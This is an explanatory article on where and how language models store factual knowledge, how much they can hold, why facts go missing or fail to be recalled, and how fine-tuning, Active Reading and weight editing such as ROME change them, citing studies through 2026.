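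To see what the keys match, the researchers sampled 160 of them from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 training fragments that most activated each one. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the word that followed the fragment that most activated its key only up to 3.5% of the time, though chance would give 0.0004%.

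A pattern such as "text about television" is also not a fact. A typical input activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value. This looks more like many weak associations adding up than like each fact being stored in its own place.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts specifically, with a method called causal tracing. It runs the model three times:

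1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model will probably lose the answer.
3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector carried information about the answer.

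The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights). Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the output of the feed-forward networks at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve the subject's properties, and that attention in later layers moves the result to the end of the sentence.

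### Whether a fact has a location

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested edits to 652 facts that the model GPT-J could state correctly, and found that causal tracing was a poor guide to where to make them. If tracing showed where a fact is stored, changing the weights there should work best. But in most layers, the strength of the tracing result had almost no correlation with the success of an edit. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. An edit can evidently change the model's answer without changing the weights where tracing locates the fact.

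More recent work suggests there may be no single place. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that has to process a name before the model can state a fact about it. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let only some layers process Merkel's vector and fed the others vectors from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the other layers to process Merkel's name.

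The necessary path averaged about six steps in LLaMA 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, and it often skipped layers. Over 80% of the facts also had a second, longer path that worked. The researchers do not know whether the models ever use these backup paths when nobody intervenes.

Whether a model can give a fact also depends on how the question is worded. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, through its training. In 47.9% of 1,031 comparisons, a fact that the model could give in one format had not become available in the other formats it had mastered, as it should have if all questions drew on one store.

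In related models, small groups of components mattered for one fact in one format. In one set of tests on countries' official languages, removing such a group cut accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%.

Results for single neurons, each of which corresponds to one key and its value, seem to conflict. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes early-layer neurons that each respond to one person or thing, even when the name is misspelt or in another language. Reversing the sign of such a neuron's activity in Qwen2.5 made the model much worse at recalling facts about that person or thing but hardly affected its recall of facts about others.

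*Darkness Visible* (2026), on the other hand, re-examines neurons that earlier researchers called "knowledge neurons". Mostly the same neurons turned up for prompts about different facts, and switching them off raised the probability of the right answer by 8 points on average. The two results are compatible if a neuron can control access to facts without containing them.

### How many facts fit

It is easier to measure how much a model can store than where. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people. They drew each person's details at random, so the amount of information is known exactly. With $12 \times 28 \times 200$ possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects of study, 263 employers and 2 pronouns, one person takes

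$$\log_2(12 \cdot 28 \cdot 200 \cdot 200 \cdot 300 \cdot 100 \cdot 263 \cdot 2) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits},$$

where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The biographies also gave each person's place of work, but this followed from the employer and so added nothing.

Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact about 1,000 times, usually in varying sentences. With 100 exposures to each fact, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Models without any feed-forward networks also came close to 2 bits, so other parts of a transformer can store facts too.

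Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used strings of random tokens instead, in which there is nothing to learn except the strings themselves. A string $x$ with information content $H(x)$ can be compressed to about $-\log_2 p_\theta(x)$ bits with the model's help, so the model has memorised

$$\text{mem}(x) = H(x) + \log_2 p_\theta(x)$$

bits of it. Adding this up over ever larger datasets, they found that GPT-style models level off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

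This figure varies between models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), using a method that follows Morris and colleagues, reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for another family of small transformers. Such measurements show how much a model stored under one training recipe, which may be less than it could have stored.

A model with 8 billion parameters could store 2 gigabytes at 2 bits per parameter, or 3.6 gigabytes at 3.6 bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even at the higher figure, it could store no more than about 0.002 bits per token, so it must lose almost all the details in its training text.

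The next table uses Allen-Zhu and Li's results to estimate how many invented people's details an 8-billion-parameter model could hold. The estimate excludes the bits needed for the names and extrapolates from experiments with synthetic data.

| Training condition | Bits per parameter | Total bits | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, no junk text | 2 | 16 billion | 336 million |
| The same, with weights then compressed to 4 bits | 0.7 | 5.6 billion | 118 million |
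| 100 exposures, no junk text | 1 | 8 billion | 168 million |
| 100 exposures, seven junk tokens per useful one | 0.05 | 0.4 billion | 8 million |
| The same, with a marker on the useful text | 0.5 | 4 billion | 84 million |

Training conditions change the result by a factor of 40 for a model of the same size. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a 7-billion-parameter model could in principle hold. Real models of about that size recall far less. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, answers about 7% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so limited capacity is unlikely to fully explain its gaps.

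### Why facts are missing

The best-documented reason a model lacks a fact is that too few training documents mention it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that contained both a question's subject and its answer. For the question about the 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, they would count documents that mention both the award and its winner, Michio Sugeno.

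Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered questions correctly more often when the training data contained more relevant documents. This held across several question sets and for models of up to 176 billion parameters. They also report evidence that the document count itself affects accuracy, which the correlation alone would not show because questions about obscure subjects may be harder in other ways. They estimated that models would need to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on the rarest facts. The count mattered less when models were given documents to read.

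*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys how models lose rare facts. A rare fact has little influence on the weights compared with the rest of the training data, and similar but more common facts can interfere with it. The model may also split an unusual name into uninformative pieces, and compressing the model after training can do further damage.

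Larger models recall more obscure facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models from many companies on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, a linear fit of accuracy against the logarithm of model size explained 91% of the variation. Newer models did no better than older ones of similar size. On reasoning tests, by contrast, small models have quickly caught up with older large ones. Li's explanation is that a model can work out the solution to a mathematics problem but not the year a student hacking contest began.

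The selection of questions probably makes the relationship look tidier than it is. Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, which favours questions that larger models answer better.

Models also lack facts from after their training cutoff, the date when developers stop collecting text. Facts that change cause more trouble than new ones, because the model still holds the old version. A model may be out of date even on events from shortly before its official cutoff. If a country changes its prime minister a month before that date, the training data will contain years of articles about the predecessor and only a few weeks' worth about the successor.

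Finally, a model can lose facts it once had. Fine-tuning, which follows the long first phase of training on general text (pretraining), changes weights that other facts depend on. But a model that stops giving an answer sometimes still stores the fact, as *Knowing but Not Saying* showed with trivia questions.

### More and better training data

The capacity experiments suggest that developers can improve pretraining by repeating valuable facts in varied wording, removing junk, and marking good sources. In the experiment with seven junk tokens for every useful one, the junk reduced the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. Placing a special token in front of every useful passage cut the loss to a factor of 2, even though nobody told the model what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a web address such as wikipedia.org at the start of a passage would have the same effect.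 More exposures also helped. At 1,000 exposures per useful fact, the model with junk in its data stored only 1.3 times less than the clean model did at 100.

Developers can also enlarge the model without adding much computation per answer. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, such models used 8.8% of their weights at a time, but ordinary models of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as much knowledge. Li's results for real models agree, since total size predicted their knowledge of rare facts better than the number of weights in use.

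### Continued pretraining and Active Reading

To teach an existing model the contents of particular documents, developers can continue its pretraining on them. Repeating the raw text works badly, because the model learns the wording without becoming much better at answering questions about it. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, had the model write its own study material instead, in two stages:

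1. The model reads a document and proposes ways to study it, such as putting events on a timeline, linking a new fact to something familiar, inventing an analogy or quizzing itself. In one version, the prompt also describes the kind of test to come, and the model first imagines likely questions.
2. The model applies each strategy to the document separately. The resulting texts become its training data.

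The main test used the 3,449 SimpleQA questions that have a Wikipedia source, with Llama 3.1 8B trained on the source articles. Each rewriting method produced about 4 billion words. The second column shows results on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, after training on those filings.

| Training | Wikipedia questions from SimpleQA | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 6.0% |
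| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, with the test described | 66.3% | 25.2% |
| None, but with the right document in the prompt | 65.9% | 44.4% |

On the Wikipedia questions, the trained model did as well from its weights as the original model did when given the article. That is a modest standard, since a larger model given the article scored 90.6%. On FinanceBench, where many questions need calculation or reasoning, providing the document still worked much better than relying on the trained model's weights.

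Active Reading worked better than generated questions and answers, although those covered slightly more of the test answers. Lin and colleagues think it helped that Active Reading's texts were more varied. The small model scored 66.3% when trained on its own material and 62.3% when trained on material written by a 70-billion-parameter model.

The method becomes much less effective on a larger body of text. The articles in the main test make up only about 0.1% of Wikipedia, and adding four or sixteen times as many others lowered the score substantially. The lower-scoring models still gave plausible answers. When asked about the 2010 Rosenblatt Award, one named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in a different year. Using a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) 30 times higher and mixing in a large share of ordinary pretraining text restored the score. It is not clear why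 the ordinary text helps the model learn unrelated facts.

Lin and colleagues then applied Active Reading to all 6 million Wikipedia articles, which produced a trillion tokens, about 170,000 per article. They mixed these tokens with an equal amount of ordinary text and went through them four times in training. The resulting model, WikiExpert, answered 23.5% of SimpleQA correctly, compared with 7.3% for Llama 8B, 17.1% for the 405-billion-parameter Llama and 24.9% for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Scores on more ordinary questions rose only slightly, from 29.0% to 31.2% on Natural Questions and from 64.3% to 68.5% on TriviaQA.

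WikiExpert shows that a model's size does not determine its knowledge of rare facts, despite the trend across conventionally trained models. But even if every question it answered correctly had a Wikipedia source, it would have answered only about 30% of the Wikipedia-sourced questions, less than half the score of the model trained on just the relevant articles. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, a model of this size should be able to store all of Wikipedia. Evidently, either current methods leave much of that capacity unused or pretraining has already filled it with other information.

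### Fine-tuning on new facts

A cheaper approach is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on example questions with the desired answers. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly this way and, as they learn them, make more mistakes about facts from their earlier training.

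Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect and looked for its cause. They asked a model each question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They called a fact known if every answer was right and unknown if none was. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other known facts left out of the training data. They counted a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model had answered the question correctly before fine-tuning.

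In the first one or two passes through the data, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters mainly learned the question format. Its accuracy on the held-out known facts peaked at 93%, then dropped by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. There was no such drop when the training data contained only known facts, so the damage came from the new facts and not from fine-tuning itself.

| What the training changed | New facts learned | Held-out known facts still right |
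|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward networks only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, no new facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

Developers who only want to teach a model a format or style can therefore train just the attention weights. The result also supports the view that feed-forward networks store most of the facts in ordinary models, although attention can store them in a model that has no feed-forward networks.

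If the new facts are wanted, Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation. They train the model on known facts for one pass, keep a frozen copy as a "teacher", and continue training on all the facts with a penalty for departing from the teacher's predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_\theta\big).$$

The first term rewards correct answers, and the second measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the teacher's. The model learned almost as many new facts as before (the difference was under 1.5 points), while the drop on known facts shrank from 15 points to about 2. Penalties on changes to the weights worked much less well.

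Both remedies also worked on Alpaca, a standard set of example instructions, although the problem was smaller there. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts from 82.0% to 79.5%, while self-distillation raised it to 85.2% and attention-only training to 86.0%. Self-distillation did not reduce the quality of the replies, but attention-only training lost some of the improvement in quality.

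Why should learning one fact damage another? The new facts might use up the model's capacity, or the training might teach it to answer whether or not it knows. Kaplan and colleagues tested a third possibility, that new facts interfere with similar old ones. They taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had names pieced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". A million facts about place-like names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points. A million about random labels lowered it by 4 at most. With 10,000 facts each, names at two intermediate degrees of resemblance fell in between:

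| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities inside the model | Drop on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Place-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Place-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Place-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The names may matter so much because of how the model stores facts. If it stores each fact as a link between a key for the subject and a value for the answer, then a training step on a new subject $j$ changes the scores for an old subject $h$ in proportion to the overlap of their keys, $k_j \cdot k_h$. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, because the model represents the two names similarly. A random label's key overlaps less with Milan's, so training on it changes the answer for Milan less. Neither limited capacity nor a general habit of answering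 would make the names matter so much.

The experiments used short questions and models of at most 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in frontier models is unknown. Kaplan and colleagues also accept that some of the "forgotten" facts may still be in the weights, with only the model's ability to retrieve them damaged.

The newly trained weights do not obviously lack room for new facts either. Many developers fine-tune only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), an adapter on a 1.5-billion-parameter model stored at least 2 bits of random text per added parameter.

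### Editing the weights directly

Knowledge editing changes one fact in a model by calculating an adjustment to its weights, without a training run over many examples. Researchers judge an edit by its reliability, generalisation and locality. Reliability means that the model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit. Generalisation means that the model also gives it when the question is reworded, and draws the right conclusions from the new fact. Locality means that the model's other answers stay the same.

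Take a model whose training ended before July 2024, when Keir Starmer replaced Rishi Sunak as British prime minister. A good edit would have these effects:

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom? | Sunak | Starmer | Reliability |
| Who heads the British government? | Sunak | Starmer | Generalisation |
| Which party does the British prime minister belong to? | Conservative | Labour | Generalisation |
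| What office does Keir Starmer hold? | Leader of the opposition | Prime minister | Generalisation |
| Who was British prime minister in 2023? | Sunak | Sunak | Locality |
| Who is the president of France? | Macron | Macron | Locality |

The method that Meng and colleagues built on their tracing results, ROME, treats one matrix $W$ in a middle feed-forward network as a memory that turns keys into values. To make the edit, it

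1. runs the model on several short texts ending in "United Kingdom" and averages the resulting keys to get $k_*$;
2. searches for a value $v_*$ that makes "Starmer" the likely answer, while keeping the model's general description of the United Kingdom as it was;
3. changes the matrix so that $k_*$ now produces $v_*$, with as little effect on other keys as possible.

The last step has an exact solution,

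$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*},$$

where $C$ records which keys tend to occur together in ordinary text. For any other key $k$, the output then changes by

$$(\hat{W} - W)k = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

The fraction equals 1 for the edited key and is close to 0 for an unrelated one, so the edit should not change the answer to the question about France. It may also fail to change the answer to "What office does Keir Starmer hold?", because that question starts from Starmer's key and not the United Kingdom's. The question about 2023 uses nearly the same key as the edited fact, so it may wrongly get the new answer.

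The direction of the edit matters for the same reason. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) gives the example of changing the completion of "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" from "France" to "England". That edit is tied to Macron's name, so it may not change how the model completes "The president of France is".

ROME does very well on simple tests. After edits to GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new answer in 99.8% of 10,000 test cases. Hase and colleagues found average success rates above 96% in GPT-J at every layer they tried except the last. But these scores measure only reliability, and ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6% on the same 10,000 cases. The usual tests of generalisation and locality also check little more than a reworded sentence and a neighbouring fact, such as whether the model still places Marseille in France after an edit about Paris,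 so they would miss most of what the table above lists.

The 2026 work on storage gives reasons to expect problems with edits in realistic use. According to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), ROME and its successors MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET all build on the finding that early and middle feed-forward networks recall facts about a subject. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds because it interrupts a necessary step in producing the answer, wherever the fact is stored. If so, the old fact could survive and reappear when the model follows another path in response to a different prompt.

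Elhelo and colleagues warn that editing a fact for one question format may not change the model's answers in other formats. They did not test this by editing any models, but their finding that different formats rely on different weights makes it plausible. Anyone who edits a fact should therefore test it with open questions, multiple-choice questions, true-or-false statements and multi-step questions that depend on it. For a fact that will change again, such as who holds an office, it is usually simpler to put a current document in the prompt.

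## Facts the model holds but fails to recall

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiProfile to distinguish recall failures from knowledge gaps. It asks several questions about each fact. Some recreate the text in which the fact probably appeared in the training data, and others ask for the fact without that context. The benchmark uses only a model's replies because companies do not release the weights or training data of their best models.

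### Encoded facts and known facts

The facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Each links two things, such as a band and the club where it first played. The one that the article mentions first is the subject, and the other is the object. A direct question asks for the object, and a reverse question asks for the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the facts and wrote ten questions for each of them:

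- two encoding tasks, in which the model reads the article's text up to the object and either completes the sentence or answers a question about it;
- two direct and two reverse questions without the article's text, one of each in the article's wording and one in everyday language;
- multiple-choice versions of those four questions.

Reverse questions often need an extra detail to have only one answer. Many films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the question has to ask which film directed by Paola Cortellesi premiered there. An automatic check with Google Search removed any fact if one of its questions had several possible answers. After a final check by hand, 2,150 facts remained.

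A model answers each question $q$ eight times. If a grading model marks $c_q$ of the replies correct and $i_q$ incorrect, the question's grade is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}.$$

Partly correct replies and refusals do not count. With $E_f$ for the two encoding tasks about a fact $f$ and $Q_f$ for the four direct and reverse questions, the definitions are

$$f \text{ is encoded} \iff \exists\, q \in E_f : g(q) > 0.5, \qquad f \text{ is known} \iff \forall\, q \in Q_f : g(q) > 0.5.$$

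Success on either encoding task is therefore enough to show that the model stores the fact, but to know it, the model has to pass all four questions. The encoding tasks never allow thinking, because a model that thinks might work out an answer it does not store. Calderon and colleagues ask the four knowledge questions both with and without thinking, which gives five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
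|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Yes or no |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

Take the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club in Manchester. The scores below are invented.

| Question | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
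| Article text ending "played their first gig at the" | 7 of 8 (0.88) | Not used |
| Article text, then "At which club did Oasis play their first gig?" | 8 of 8 (1.00) | Not used |
| Direct: "At which club did Oasis play their first gig?" | 7 of 8 (0.88) | 8 of 8 (1.00) |
| Direct, reworded: "Where did Oasis first play live?" | 6 of 8 (0.75) | 8 of 8 (1.00) |
| Reverse: "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" | 2 of 8 (0.25) | 7 of 8 (0.88) |
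| Reverse, reworded: "Who made their live debut at the Boardwalk?" | 3 of 6 (0.50) | 6 of 8 (0.75) |

The model twice declined to answer the last question, so only six replies count, and a grade of exactly 0.50 is not enough to pass. The model encodes the fact but does not count as knowing it without thinking, because it fails both reverse questions. With thinking it passes all four questions, so the profile is recall with thinking. An ordinary benchmark that asked only which band debuted at the Boardwalk would have recorded an error, and a developer might have concluded that the training data needed more about Oasis.

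### What frontier models fail to recall

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, the newest of them from late 2025. These are the shares of facts in each profile for four of them, in per cent:

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Inference without encoding | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
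| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro encodes 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encodes 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro fails to recall 26% of all the facts despite encoding them, and GPT-5 fails to recall 34%. Thinking reduces these recall failures to 11% and 12%. In the Gemma family, larger models have far fewer encoding failures, but recall failures rise from 13% to about 32%.

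Rare facts are harder to recall even when the model stores them. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia articles and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth, a gap of 5 points. Without thinking, it recalls 84.6% of the popular facts it encodes and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. For frontier models, the number of documents that mention a fact therefore seems to matter more for recall than for storage, at least for facts that appear in Wikipedia.

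Rewording a question made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. This is compatible with Elhelo and colleagues' finding that a model may give a fact in one format but not in another, because the tests compared everyday and article-like wordings of open questions, which have the same format.

Requiring a model to pass all four questions makes its recall look worse than a typical user would find it. GPT-5 passes both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encodes and both reverse questions for 74.0%, but it passes all four for only about 65%. This means it fails in both directions on roughly 8%. In most of the other failures, it answers reliably in only one direction.

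### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A". They fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on short sentences about invented celebrities. Some gave the description first, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", and others gave the name first.

| Order in the training sentences | Same order in the question | Opposite order |
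|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When the training sentences put the name before the description, models asked a question containing the description gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Adding paraphrases, more data, or other facts stated in both orders did not help. A model such as GPT-4 easily infers "B is A" when the prompt itself contains "A is B", so the failure is not due to poor logic.

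Next-token training may explain why models fail to recall facts in reverse. A sentence that begins with a name teaches the model to predict the description from the name, but not the name from the description. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation, reporting that GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in text, reached about 80% on a reversed task on which Llama scored 0%.

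Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. When asked to name parents of 1,000 celebrities, it succeeded 79% of the time, but when given the parent and asked for the celebrity, it succeeded only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment because the parent-to-celebrity questions included only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appears in its training data. OpenAI may also have trained the model not to reveal information about private individuals, although Llama models without such training showed the same pattern.

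Calderon and colleagues add that models can often recognise a reverse answer that they fail to produce. In the multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

The multiple-choice results do not quite establish that, because when "Oasis" is among the options, the model can start from Oasis and check where the band first played, which is the direction it learned. Some options are also easy to rule out. For example, "Friends Again" is one of the four choices in a question about which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. Still, the results show that the model stores enough to identify the answer, so more training on the same fact in the same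 order is unlikely to be the best remedy.

### Why thinking helps

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not otherwise recall, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. It helped most where recall without thinking was weakest. It narrowed the gap between popular and rare facts from 21 points to 12.5 in Gemini 3 Pro, and the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2 in GPT-5.

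Why thinking helps is not obvious, since recalling where Oasis first played requires no reasoning steps. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. It might let the model infer the answer, for example from the facts that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club for new bands. Or it might help the model recall a fact it already stores.

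Luck cannot explain the main result, because models trained to think became more consistent as well as more accurate. Inference is harder to rule out, but a model that lacks one fact about a band probably also lacks the facts it would need to infer it. For questions that need only one fact, Calderon and colleagues prefer the simpler explanation that thinking improves access to stored facts. Luck may explain much of the gain for the Gemma models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, not trained to think. They more often got at least one reply right but became less consistent.

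In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why thinking helps models recall facts, using models whose thinking can be switched on and off. The extra text may help simply by giving the model more computation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take between reading a question and producing the first token of its answer. Each token of thinking adds another pass through the layers, and later tokens can build on the results.

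To test this, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the words "Let me think." repeated until the text was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about people and things. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length of the filler mattered. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit increased as the filler lengthened to about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

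The content of the thinking matters too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking switched off. This worked better than filler of similar length. They call the effect factual priming, by analogy with how one idea brings related ideas to mind in people. It may also explain why the article's text helps so much in WikiProfile's encoding tasks, since that text consists of related facts.

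The main example is the question "Who was the tenth king of Nepal?" Without thinking, the model answered Jitari Malla. With a list of the first nine kings, it correctly answered Birendra, but with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king. Answering this question practically requires counting, though, so the list is also a step in working out the answer. The comparison across many questions is better evidence for priming than this example.

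How much each mechanism contributes depends on the measure. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the gain to recalled facts, but they focus on pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. Drawing up to 100 samples shows which answers a model can reach at all, but it also rewards spreading guesses over many plausible years or names. The same paper reports that, with ordinary thinking, single answers are correct 27.9% of the time on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. If those figures cover the same questions as the filler test, meaningless text produced more than three quarters of the improvement.

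Priming can also mislead, because the model may get the related facts wrong. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every fact in the thinking was correct, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. This gap is partly due to hard questions, which produce more false facts in the thinking and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between attempts at the same question.

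### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers who can read a model's internal vectors do not have to rely on its replies. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure knowledge of a fact by ranking. They collect plausible answers to a question, score each one, and calculate the share of pairs in which a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one:

$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{b \in B} \mathbb{1}[\,S(a) > S(b)\,],$$

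where $A$ holds the correct answers, $B$ the incorrect ones, and $S$ is the scoring method. A score can come from the model's output, such as the probability of generating the answer or of calling it true. It can also come from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal vectors and estimates whether an answer is correct. A model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks answers better than every score based on its output.

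One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" about 1% and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. The two correct and four incorrect candidates formed eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking by probability put the correct answer first in three pairs, for a $K$ of 0.375. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, even though the model had never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

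Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher than the best score from the output. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model produced no correct answer in 1,000 samples. Sampling more answers would help little with these questions.

These results are evidence that recall failures exist, and the method does not depend on Wikipedia passages. They are weaker evidence of how common the failures are in frontier models, because the three models tested had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and the questions covered only spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers also trained the probe on other questions of the same four kinds, so it may have partly learned what a plausible manufacturer looks like. Calderon and colleagues suggest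 that much hidden knowledge may be knowledge that the right prompt would bring out.

### How far the conclusion holds

The claim that frontier models store nearly everything is based on facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which models are especially likely to have learned. Developers usually include Wikipedia in their training data, and opening paragraphs contain the best-known facts about a subject. A fact from a hospital guideline or a county court judgment may appear in far fewer documents, so the result does not show that models store 95% of such material.

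"Encoded" also means only that the model can complete a passage, and a strong model might infer the missing words from about 100 words of context without having stored them. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts, and Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts tested with the same passages, so a weak model cannot infer most answers from the context. A stronger model can guess better, however. Testing the models on passages about events after their training cutoff would show how often they guess correctly.

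Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested this objection with a much smaller hint. They started a model's reply with the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. In 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. But the first token may also help a model guess, just as a person told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris.

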